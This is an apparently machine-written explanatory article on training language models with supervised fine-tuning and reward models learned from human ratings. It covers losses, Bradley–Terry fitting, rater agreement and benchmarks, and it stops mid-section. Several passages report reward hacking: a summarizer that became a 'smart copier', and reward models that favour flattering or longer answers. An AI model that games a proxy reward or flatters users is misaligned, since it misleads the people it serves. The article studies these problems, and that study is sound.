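# Combining reward models with supervised fine-tuning: training language models on human ratings

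## What supervised fine-tuning and reward models each do

People can teach a language model by writing good answers for it to imitate or by judging the answers it produces. The first method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further trains a pretrained language model to reproduce example answers. The second method requires far more judgements than people can supply, so developers collect a limited number of human ratings, train a second model, the reward model, to predict them, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI combined the two methods for ChatGPT in 2022, and many other developers have done so since.

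### Imitating good answers

A language model begins as a predictor of text. During pretraining its developers run it through an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, and adjust it so that it gives high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in view of the tokens before it. The probability of a whole answer is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

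where x is the prompt, y the answer, and y₁, y₂, y₃ its tokens. The symbol π stands for the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for the model under training, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. When the model replies, it draws tokens one by one according to these probabilities, which is why a single prompt can bring out many different answers.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A pretrained model may therefore produce likely text that isn't helpful. Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models at the Allen Institute for AI, gives an example in his *RLHF Book*. Given the opening "The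 president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, some dated news items and a note on what sort of year 2009 was. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model of the same size, replies in two sentences with the president's name and the dates of his two terms. The base model also gave the right name, but it had no tendency to stop there. Tülu 3 went through preference training as well as supervised fine-tuning, so the contrast shows the effect of the whole sequence. Rambling is a mild problem, but a pretrained model will also reproduce the harmful and biased speech in its data, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) stresses.

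Supervised fine-tuning uses the same prediction task as pretraining, but with different text. People write answers, called *demonstrations*, to many prompts, and developers adjust the model to make each token of those answers more probable. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is also the same, except that it usually excludes the prompt's tokens. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of his online course that the model therefore learns to respond to prompts rather than write them. Other language models now write much of the example text in training sets, but developers calculate the loss in the same way.

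Imitation works as well as it does because a pretrained model can already produce good answers, and training makes them more likely than the many others it could give. Lambert estimates that as few as 1,000 to 10,000 good examples can be enough for a particular field, which would be hard to explain if the examples also had to supply the knowledge. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training on one or a few graphics processors, holds that supervised fine-tuning teaches form and preference training teaches taste. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, instead treat supervised fine-tuning as a stage that builds capability. They trained on nine million examples. After that stage alone, their model beat the vendor's own finished release, built on the same base, on two competition-mathematics tests (90.8 against 84.2,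 and 90.0 against 86.5), though it trailed on GPQA, a test of science questions (68.2 against 73.9). Both descriptions are probably right for the amounts of data they concern. A few thousand examples mostly set how the model answers, while millions, many with long worked reasoning, can also make it more capable.

### What imitation leaves out

The loss in supervised fine-tuning depends only on the probability that the model gives to the demonstration, so a lower loss does not always mean better output. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons. First, the loss does not distinguish grave errors from trivial ones. If a demonstration says that a shop opens on Tuesday, giving some probability to "Wednesday" raises the loss exactly as much as giving the same probability to a harmless rewording. Second, training pushes the model towards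 every demonstration, including the careless ones. Third, the model continues human-written text during training but its own text in use, so an early error can lead it into situations that no demonstration covers.

Supervised fine-tuning also doesn't rank the answers that weren't demonstrated. A demonstration is a single answer, and the model could have given thousands of others to the same prompt. Raising the demonstration's probability lowers the probability of other answers, since probabilities sum to one, but the loss is the same whether the answer that becomes less likely is a fabrication or a decent alternative. Feedback on whole answers shows which of the model's own answers are better than others and which ones to avoid.

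The people who write demonstrations can often judge an answer that they could not have written themselves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built their method around tasks where a person can recognise the desired behaviour without being able to show it. For example, few people could control a simulated robot's joints well enough to make it do a backflip, but anyone can watch two short clips and pick the one that looks more like a backflip. About an hour of such choices was enough to train the movement. Something similar seems to hold for prose. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, raters preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to those written by the posters, even after a correction for length. A model that only imitated the posters would have had no obvious way to write better summaries than theirs.

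The argument is limited because some answers are as hard to judge as to write. A reader who could not write a proof may also miss a gap in one, and raters in that position reward only what they can notice.

### A learned stand-in for the rater

A *rater* is a person who judges model answers, and a *comparison* records that a rater preferred one answer to another for the same prompt. The policy produces too many answers in training for raters to judge them all. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), each training run drew two million answers from the policy. Two of the tasks were about style and asked for cheerful or vividly descriptive continuations of a passage. For these, 5,000 human choices were enough because a reward model scored the other answers.

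A *reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. It is normally a language model whose last layer outputs a score instead of probabilities for the next token. Developers train it so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts the odds that a rater would prefer one to the other. Because the predictions depend only on this difference, adding ten points to every score would not change them.

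A reward model is a proxy for the raters, whose choices are a proxy for *true quality*, meaning the qualities the developers wanted the ratings to capture, such as accuracy and usefulness. A bad answer can therefore earn a high score either because the reward model mispredicts the raters or because it correctly predicts raters who are wrong.

Either gap becomes more serious once a model is trained to raise the score. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure that tracks something well tends to stop doing so when it becomes the target. Exam results that reflect good teaching, for example, can stop reflecting it once a school teaches to the exam. Ziegler and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They told raters to penalise inaccurate summaries but said nothing about copying, and some raters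 appear to have used copied sentences as a quick sign of accuracy. After 60,000 ratings, the policy had become what they call a "smart copier", lifting whole sentences from the source. Raters liked its summaries better than ones written by people, but no better than an article's first three sentences. Nobody had intended this, and it is hard to say whether the reward model did anything wrong. The RLHF Book treats the danger as inherent, because the reward is at best a proxy for what developers want. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the reward-model score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

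One precaution is to limit how far the policy moves from a fixed starting point, called the *reference model*. That requires a measure of distance, and the usual one is *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). Take the answers that the policy now produces. For each one, divide the probability that the policy gives it by the probability that the reference model gives it, and take the natural logarithm of the ratio. The KL divergence is the average:

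KL(π, π_ref) = average, over answers y drawn from π, of log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is measured in nats. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. A policy that dropped half of the reference model's answers, counted by probability, and doubled the probability of the rest would have a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Because the divergence is averaged over the policy's own answers, it grows fast when the policy favours answers the reference model would almost never write, but only modestly when the policy gives up answers the reference model often wrote.

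### Where the two kinds of training meet

Developers usually make both the policy and the reward model from copies of the supervised model, replacing the output layer with a scoring layer in the reward model. The reward model therefore starts with what the supervised model learned about language. Raters mostly compare answers from the supervised model, so the reward model learns to score the kind of text the policy produces at first. The two models need not be the same size. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) even for a policy with 175 billion, because this saved computing power and training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

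A reward model can also influence supervised fine-tuning. In *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, developers sample a batch of answers to each prompt, keep those that the reward model scores highest, and fine-tune on them as if they were demonstrations. Lambert calls this the simplest thing one can do with a reward model. It trains the model by imitation, but adds the ranking of answers that imitation alone lacks. Ouyang and colleagues used reward-model scores differently, to choose which version of their supervised model to keep. Their model's loss on held-out demonstrations, the usual test, got worse after one pass through the data. Its reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving with further passes, and they trained for sixteen.

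The supervised model also anchors reinforcement learning. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the policy repeatedly answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty on KL divergence from the supervised model, used here as the reference model, limits how far the policy moves from it. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model trained on, where its scores are most reliable. The reference model doesn't have to be trained on demonstrations. In their main runs, Ziegler and colleagues used a pretrained model that had not been, though for the style tasks they had trained it further on books. But a model that already answers questions sensibly is a better reference.

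According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams rarely go through this sequence only once; they keep revising the preference data and the reward models as they go.

### From Atari games to chat assistants

The method came out of work on games and robots. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, fitted a reward model to people's choices between clips one or two seconds long, then trained agents on its scores in Atari games and simulated robotics. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. In 2018 *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, added demonstrations to the comparisons and beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. Ziegler and colleagues moved the approach to language in 2019, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and already including the KL penalty.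 In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues used larger models, supervised the raters more closely, and started both the policy and the reward model from a supervised model. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied the same steps to a much broader range of requests, most of which customers had typed into earlier versions of the InstructGPT models. Raters preferred the result to GPT-3, and OpenAI later described ChatGPT's training as the same method with small changes in data collection. Since 2023 developers have also been able to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, most often by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents as the one-stage alternative. By 2026 training on human preferences was one of several parts of post-training (everything done to a model after pretraining). Chang and colleagues, for example, put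 RLHF last of eight stages, use it for open-ended answers that no program can check, and commission no new human ratings for it.

### A running example

Suppose a user describes a plan to open a café and asks whether it will work, and the policy has only three possible answers. Answer A lists general tips for new businesses and doesn't address the plan. Answer B is short and points out that the rent is higher than the likely takings. Answer C is long, opens by admiring the user's vision, and gently mentions the rent problem somewhere in the middle.

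| Answer | Supervised model's probability | Reward-model score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: general tips | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B: short and to the point | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| C: long and flattering | 0.2 | 2 | 0.5 |

The supervised model gives the most probability to A, the worst answer, which could easily happen if many of its demonstrations contained general advice. The reward model correctly ranks A last but wrongly places C above B, perhaps because raters favored length and praise, or perhaps because the reward model learned the wrong pattern from sound ratings. Score and quality are on separate scales, so the 1 in B's score and the 1 in its quality are unrelated. In real training, developers don't have the last column. They see only the scores, and human ratings for as many answers as they can afford.

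## Training on demonstrations and collecting human comparisons

In the café example, the supervised model gave a probability of 0.5 to the worst of its three answers. Such probabilities depend on the demonstrations and how long developers train the model on them. The reward model's mistaken preference for C over B comes from the ratings, which depend on whom the developers asked, what they asked, and which answers they asked about.

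### Fitting a model to demonstrations

For a prompt x with demonstration y, the supervised loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the demonstration:

loss = −log π(y | x) = −[ log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + … ]

Developers average this loss over many demonstrations, usually per token, and adjust the model's parameters to lower the average. If B is the demonstration for the café prompt, the loss starts at −log 0.3, or about 1.20, and falls to 0.51 once the model gives B a probability of 0.6.

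For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. The contractors wrote the demonstrations and later supplied the comparisons. Each stage of training had its own set of prompts:

| Training stage | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts typed by customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
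| Comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

Contractors wrote most of the first set because customers rarely typed instructions into the original GPT-3. The total of nearly 13,000 training items overstates the set's variety, since the team made several items from some of the contractors' prompts. Each of these prompts had one instruction and several worked examples, and the team sampled different examples for each item. The demonstrations were also short, and half of those for contractors' prompts had 18 tokens or fewer. The third set needed no human answers or ratings.

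Hand-written answers matter less than they did in 2022. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his RLHF Book, that early post-training relied heavily on carefully written human answers, but developers now spend more of their human effort on prompts and on tasks at the edge of what models can do.

### When to stop training

Developers usually hold back some demonstrations and track the model's loss on them, called the *validation loss*. When it starts to rise, the model is fitting the particular wording of its training examples, and the standard advice is to stop training. InstructGPT's team trained well past that point, making sixteen passes through the data (*epochs*) in total. They judged the model by reward-model scores instead, which they found predicted human preferences better than validation loss did.

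The café example shows how the two measures can conflict. Suppose B is a held-out demonstration, and further training on other prompts moves the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.15, 0.25 and 0.6. The loss on B rises from 1.20 to 1.39. But the average true quality of the model's answers also rises, from 0.40 to 0.55, because probability moved mainly from A to C, which is at least better than A. The average reward-model score rises more, from 0.70 to 1.45, because the reward model overrates C. A reward model can therefore detect improvements that validation loss misses, but choosing a version by its score also favours versions that give answers it overrates. This risk is probably small when there are only a handful of versions to choose from and human ratings are used as a check.

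These sixteen-epoch models, the best supervised models by human ratings, served as the baseline in InstructGPT's evaluations. Reinforcement learning started from separate models. Ouyang and colleagues trained these for only two epochs, with 10% pretraining text mixed in, and chose the learning rate by the loss on both the demonstrations and the pretraining text.

### What to ask a rater

Raters can score each answer or compare answers with each other. Scores carry more information in principle, and Ziegler and colleagues began with scores from 1 to 10, but they ran into practical problems. Good raters used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the policy changed and they got used to its new output. When most scores were 7 or 8, a careless rater could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. The team switched to asking raters for the best of four answers,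 which also spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more answers.

InstructGPT's raters both scored and ranked answers. They gave each answer a score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Then they ranked all the answers to the prompt, between four and nine of them, with ties allowed. The reward model was trained on the rankings. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. These comparisons are not independent judgements, because a rater who puts B above C and C above A has also put B above A.

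In a third format, raters judge how much better one answer is than another. Stiennon and colleagues had raters use a nine-point scale to record how confident they were that one summary in a pair was better. Before seeing the original post, the raters also wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss. Lambert notes that developers often collect such degrees of preference but reduce them to a win or loss before fitting the reward model.

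A comparison in any format judges an answer only against the others shown. If the policy produces only A and C for the café prompt, a sensible rater picks C, and nothing in the record indicates that a better answer was possible. Lambert points out that a model can still learn from a pair of wrong answers, as long as one is less wrong than the other.

The instructions given to raters matter at least as much as the format. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. They also told raters to reward epistemic humility, and suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on easy questions. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed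 the factors involved.

### When raters reward something else

Raters' standards can differ widely from researchers'. The summarization models that Ziegler and colleagues trained ended up as "smart copiers", and raters preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The researchers did not believe the summaries were that good, and concluded that raters had been judging something other than the quality they wanted the model to learn.

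The team measured how often people agreed when choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, where random choices would agree 25% of the time. Two raters agreed 46% of the time, a rater and an author 38%, and two authors 61%. The raters seem to have shared a standard that the authors didn't hold, although margins of error of up to five points leave the size of the gap uncertain. The team calculated these figures only after collecting the data. Because they also gathered ratings continuously while the policy trained, the reward model might already have learned from a poor rater's work by the time they identified that person.

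Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier project, redesigned the procedure. They collected ratings in large batches and retrained the models between batches, which left time to check the work. They made many comparisons themselves before writing the instructions. New raters went through paid training, where for some comparisons they saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It paid them by the hour, so they didn't earn more by rushing. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could spot disagreements and discuss them in a chat room, in office hours or on video calls. Most batches also included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones, which the researchers used to check whether raters'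 standards were drifting.

After these changes, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a subset of pairs, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

### What 73% agreement implies

| Source | Task | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four Reddit summaries | Raters with each other | 46% |
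| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four Reddit summaries | Authors with raters | 38% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two Reddit summaries | Raters with researchers | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two Reddit summaries | Raters with each other | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to varied requests | Training raters with each other | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to varied requests | Held-out raters with each other | 77.3% |

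The held-out raters in the last row supplied no training data and, unlike the training raters, had not passed a screening test. Screening therefore doesn't seem to explain the agreement, though one group may have judged more difficult answers than the other.

Agreement among raters limits how well any model can predict them. Suppose two raters drawn at random from the same pool judge a pair of responses independently, and let p be the share of the pool that holds the majority view. The two agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is the same for every pair, agreement of 72.6% means that p is about 0.84, and a perfect model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single rater 84% of the time. If instead everyone agrees on some pairs and the pool splits evenly on the rest, about 45% of pairs are unanimous, and the perfect model would match a rater on those and on half of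 the others, or 72.6% in all. Any other mixture puts the ceiling between these two values. InstructGPT's reward model predicted its training raters' choices 72.4% of the time, which is quite good given a ceiling of 73% to 84%.

Extra raters can correct for one person's slips, but they don't help with pairs on which people are evenly divided. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common choice of three raters, instead of one rater's choice, increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, so at least some of the disagreement must have come from slips. Researchers who discussed a comparison reached about 95% agreement, though some may have been persuaded by the others. The team still collected only one rating for most pairs because they considered a rating of a new pair more useful than a second rating of an old one.

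Discarding doubtful data generally made the reward model less accurate. Ratings that raters had marked as low-confidence were less useful than the others but still helped, and leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers didn't improve the model.

None of these measures removes an error that raters share. If most raters like long answers that open with praise, as they may in the café example, adding raters will only confirm C's lead over B.

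### Where comparisons come from now

The usefulness of ratings depends partly on which model writes the answers being compared. Developers prefer *on-policy* data, meaning answers from the model in training or a closely related one, so that the reward model scores text similar to what it was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues tested this by training one policy with ratings of its own output as it changed and another with ratings of only the original model's output. Raters preferred the first policy's summaries of Reddit posts about two thirds of the time, but the choice of data made no difference on the simple style tasks. Lambert considers on-policy data important for effective RLHF but acknowledges that developers have published little about how much they need.

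Developers have to buy on-policy data again for each new model. Lambert says a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyers expect to throw out more of the early batches, and hope that by the fourth or fifth week the data is visibly improving the model. Few developers share the data they buy. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) cited an outside estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2, none of which was public. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preference data.

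*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the third in that series, describes 40,476 samples judged by more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, work experience in software to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in each of 13 languages. They could search the web but not use language models. Three to five raters compared each pair of answers on a six-step scale, from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better", and wrote a sentence or two of justification. The answers came from 17 existing models, so the data is off-policy for anyone training a different model.

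Wang and colleagues computed the data set's agreement after keeping only the three ratings of each pair that agreed best and dropping pairs on which even those three were far apart. The resulting weighted Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily, is 0.89. That looks far higher than anything in the table above, but it describes the cleaned data and is weak evidence of how often experts disagree before such filtering. Scale AI's raters mostly chose "better" in one direction or the other, while the ratings from another vendor, the translation company Translated, clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues can't say whether training or easier prompts caused this difference.

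Ordinary users are a cheaper source of comparisons. On the website Arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for one. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 such conversations from April to July 2025, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* presents 128,287 of them under an open licence, including ties and rejections of both answers. These raters know what they meant by their prompt, whereas InstructGPT's contractors had to guess a customer's intention. But nobody trains or screens them, and people may be easier to flatter when they judge replies to their own messages. Lambert mentions the open question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers.

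Language models can also judge answers, so new teams often skip human data. According to Wang and colleagues, early public data sets such as UltraFeedback (2023) used GPT-4 as the judge, which scored 86% on RewardBench, a test for reward models on which the leaders had passed 95% by May 2025. GPT-4 also tended to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. Because GPT-4 is an old model, these results are weak evidence about current judges. Wang and colleagues' other argument is less dated. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to rate answers, although they had the strongest models.

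Human labels aren't a fully reliable standard either. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checked existing data sets with an independent reward model and reports that the model fairly often scored the rejected answer higher, both in GPT-4's labels and in the human ratings of the first HelpSteer set. This doesn't show which is right, since the reward model also learned from ratings. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combines human and machine labelling, and its experiments suggest that stating the criterion matters a lot. Language models labelled pairs better when they first received a description of the preference at issue.

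### Whose preferences, and whether there is one

InstructGPT learned from a narrow group of people. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. The researchers chose contractors partly for how often they agreed with the researchers' own judgments, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) singles out this criterion. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which skewed the customer group towards those employees' networks. Ouyang and colleagues report these facts and claim only to have matched the preferences of a particular group.

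A broader group would disagree more, and not always by mistake. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that disagreement can reflect an ambiguous request or a real difference in values. It cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries that found preferences varied by person and context, and 2026 work by Ali and colleagues in which the demographic mix of the raters changed how the trained model behaved. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a more basic problem, which is that not every rating expresses a stable preference. Some express a weak preference that the question itself helped to create, and others express none because the rater had to choose an answer. Researchers have no good way yet to tell these kinds of rating apart, and averaging treats them all the same.

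One partial remedy is to keep the proportion of raters who preferred each response. If 60% of raters prefer B to C and 40% prefer C, a majority vote records only that B won. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead trains on the proportions, using four public data sets with several ratings per pair, including HelpSteer3. A reward model fitted to the proportions would score B higher than C by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, a much smaller gap than a unanimous vote would give. But simply pooling opposed preferences can backfire. In early experiments for Skywork-Reward-V2, reward models trained on conflicting pairs tended to rely on superficial features such as text format.

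Even if a score difference of 0.41 accurately reflects the split in preferences, a policy trained only to maximise the score gives B to everyone, including the 40% who wanted C. Ouyang and colleagues suggested models that developers or users could adapt to different groups, but noted that somebody would still have to choose the groups.

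## Fitting the reward model and testing it before use

Most reward models share one assumption about how people choose, under which a 60–40 split among raters corresponds to a score gap of 0.41. That assumption also limits what a score can mean. After fitting the reward model, developers still have to decide whether it is good enough to train a policy on. Its accuracy is the obvious measure, but only part of the evidence they need.

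### From choices to scores

A reward model replaces the supervised model's output layer with a layer that has a single output, the score. Stiennon and colleagues started this layer from random weights. The score is a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers at the answer's last token, because that is the only position where the network has processed the whole prompt and answer. Training adjusts the new weights along with the rest of the model.

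Raters supply choices, so developers need a rule that connects choices to scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j at

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

An answer with three times the strength of another should therefore win three comparisons out of four. A network's output can be negative, so Lambert writes each strength as e^r, where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the first answer's strength then gives

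P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here y_w is the answer the rater preferred and y_l is the other one.

| Score gap | Predicted share preferring the higher-scored answer | Loss if the rater agrees | Loss if the rater disagrees |
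|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

In the café example, the flattering answer C scores one point more than the blunt answer B, so the reward model predicts that 73% of raters would choose C. Training on a rating that favors C widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, the probability the model gave to B being chosen. Training on a rating that favors B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. These effects cancel out when 73% of raters choose C. If only 60% did, training would shrink the gap to 0.41 points.

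The formula also implies that if 73% of raters prefer answer C to B and 73% prefer B to A, then 88% prefer C to A, whatever raters really think of that pair. Lambert calls Bradley–Terry a useful approximation and not a law of nature. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score gap inside the loss, so that a strongly preferred answer needed a wider lead to reach the same loss. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after its benefit shrank at larger scale.

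The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so adding ten points to the score of every answer about cafés would leave it unchanged. A café answer with a score of 2 therefore isn't necessarily better than a tax answer with a score of 1. After training, Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. both shifted all scores by a constant so that human-written answers averaged zero. A positive score then means, roughly, that an answer is better than a typical human-written one. The shift doesn't change any rankings or remove any differences between prompts.

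In an InstructGPT ranking of nine answers, each answer appeared in eight comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model was trained on the same answer in up to eight separate updates and overfitted within a single pass through the data. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update and averaging their losses. The model then scored each answer only once, which saved a lot of computation, and its accuracy on held-out comparisons improved considerably.

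Lambert describes one pass through the data as normal practice, again to avoid overfitting. That rule may be too strict. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models under controlled conditions in *RewardBench 2*, and eight of the eighteen best were trained for two passes.

### Which pairs to train on

Developers often create comparisons by drawing n answers to a prompt, asking a judge for the best, and pairing it with a random or the worst answer from the same batch. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a reward model learns from such pairs. In their simplest case the rejected answer is a fresh draw from the policy. The fitted score is then, up to a constant for each prompt,

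r(x, y) = log [ P_best(y | x) / π(y | x) ]

where P_best is the probability that y is the best of n answers.

Suppose a judge who knows true quality picks the better of two café answers. The formula puts C above A by 0.87 and B above C by 0.35, although both steps in true quality are 0.5. With eight answers per batch, the gaps grow to 3.54 and 2.46. The order is right in both cases, but the size of a gap also depends on how common the answers are and on n, the number of answers per batch. Pukdee and colleagues show that the gap between two answers widens as more probability lies between them in the ranking.

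In practice, both answers come from the same batch, so the chosen one is always truly better. Training can then lower the loss indefinitely by widening the gaps between scores, and the result depends on how far the reward model's scores can spread. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, for models with bounded scores, the result approaches the simpler case as n grows.

A larger n makes each comparison more clear-cut, but middling answers are compared with each other less often. In the simpler case, going from two café answers to eight cuts comparisons between A and C from 25% of usable pairs to 4%. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large n when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating answers is the main cost. Their experiments on synthetic and real data support the predicted trade-off.

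### Testing against raters

The standard test is accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the rater preferred. To find out whether InstructGPT's reward models had learned only the habits of particular raters, Ouyang and colleagues divided the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Accuracy was 69.6% on raters left out of training, compared with 72.4% on raters included in it. Most of what the models learned evidently carried over from one rater to another. But the company had recruited and instructed all five groups in the same way, so the result is weak evidence about people outside that pool.

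Reward models become more accurate with more data and more parameters. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the model's size added about 1.8. At those rates, going from the smallest data set to the largest would add a little over 3 points, and from the smallest model to the largest about 11. The 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on all the data, came close to the accuracy of a single human rater. It also transferred fairly well to news articles, which it had not trained on, agreeing with raters 66.5% of the time, while raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time.

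An average can hide systematic mistakes, so Stiennon and colleagues also built test pairs that isolated particular kinds of difference:

| Test pair | Reward model, 1.3 billion parameters | Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | Human evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary and a minimally edited, improved version | 79.4% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| A human-written summary and a copy with the people's roles swapped | 92.9% | 97.2% | – |
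| As in the first row, but only edits that shortened the summary | – | 62.6% | 76.4% |

The percentages are the share of pairs in which the model or the evaluators favoured the better version. In the second row, swapping who did what to whom leaves almost every word in place, so a model that only recognised good vocabulary would fail. The third row shows a bias towards longer text. People also found shortening edits harder to recognise as improvements, but the reward model fell 14 points behind them, compared with less than 2 points on edits in general. A test on ordinary comparisons could easily have missed this bias, and a policy trained on the scores may learn to exploit it.

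Accuracy also falls as the policy improves. On pairs of summaries from the policy trained with human feedback, the reward models matched raters' choices only 62% of the time. ROUGE, an older measure that counts words shared with a reference summary, matched raters' choices about 57% of the time on the supervised model's summaries but about 50% on these, no better than chance.

### Public benchmarks

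Developers who download a reward model usually have no ratings of their own to test it on. *RewardBench* (2024) gave them a common test, with prompts about chat, reasoning and safety, each paired with a better and a worse answer. After the leading models came close to full marks, Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2, on which models score about 20 points lower on average. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with four answers, only one of them correct, so random guessing is right 25% of the time on these prompts. About 70% of the prompts are unreleased questions from real users, so models are less likely to have trained on them.

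Some of the tasks are quite mechanical. One group of prompts adds a constraint, such as answering without the letter u, and only one of the four answers obeys it. In mid-2025 the best model overall, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on that group. Another group contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one and give "red" and "green" similar scores. If it scored "red" much higher, a policy trained on its scores would lose variety for no reason.

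### Whether accuracy predicts a better policy

The benchmark predicts a reward model's performance much better in some uses than in others. In *best-of-n* sampling, developers draw n answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest, without further training. Malik and colleagues tried 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers per prompt, on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between benchmark scores and results on these tests was 0.87.

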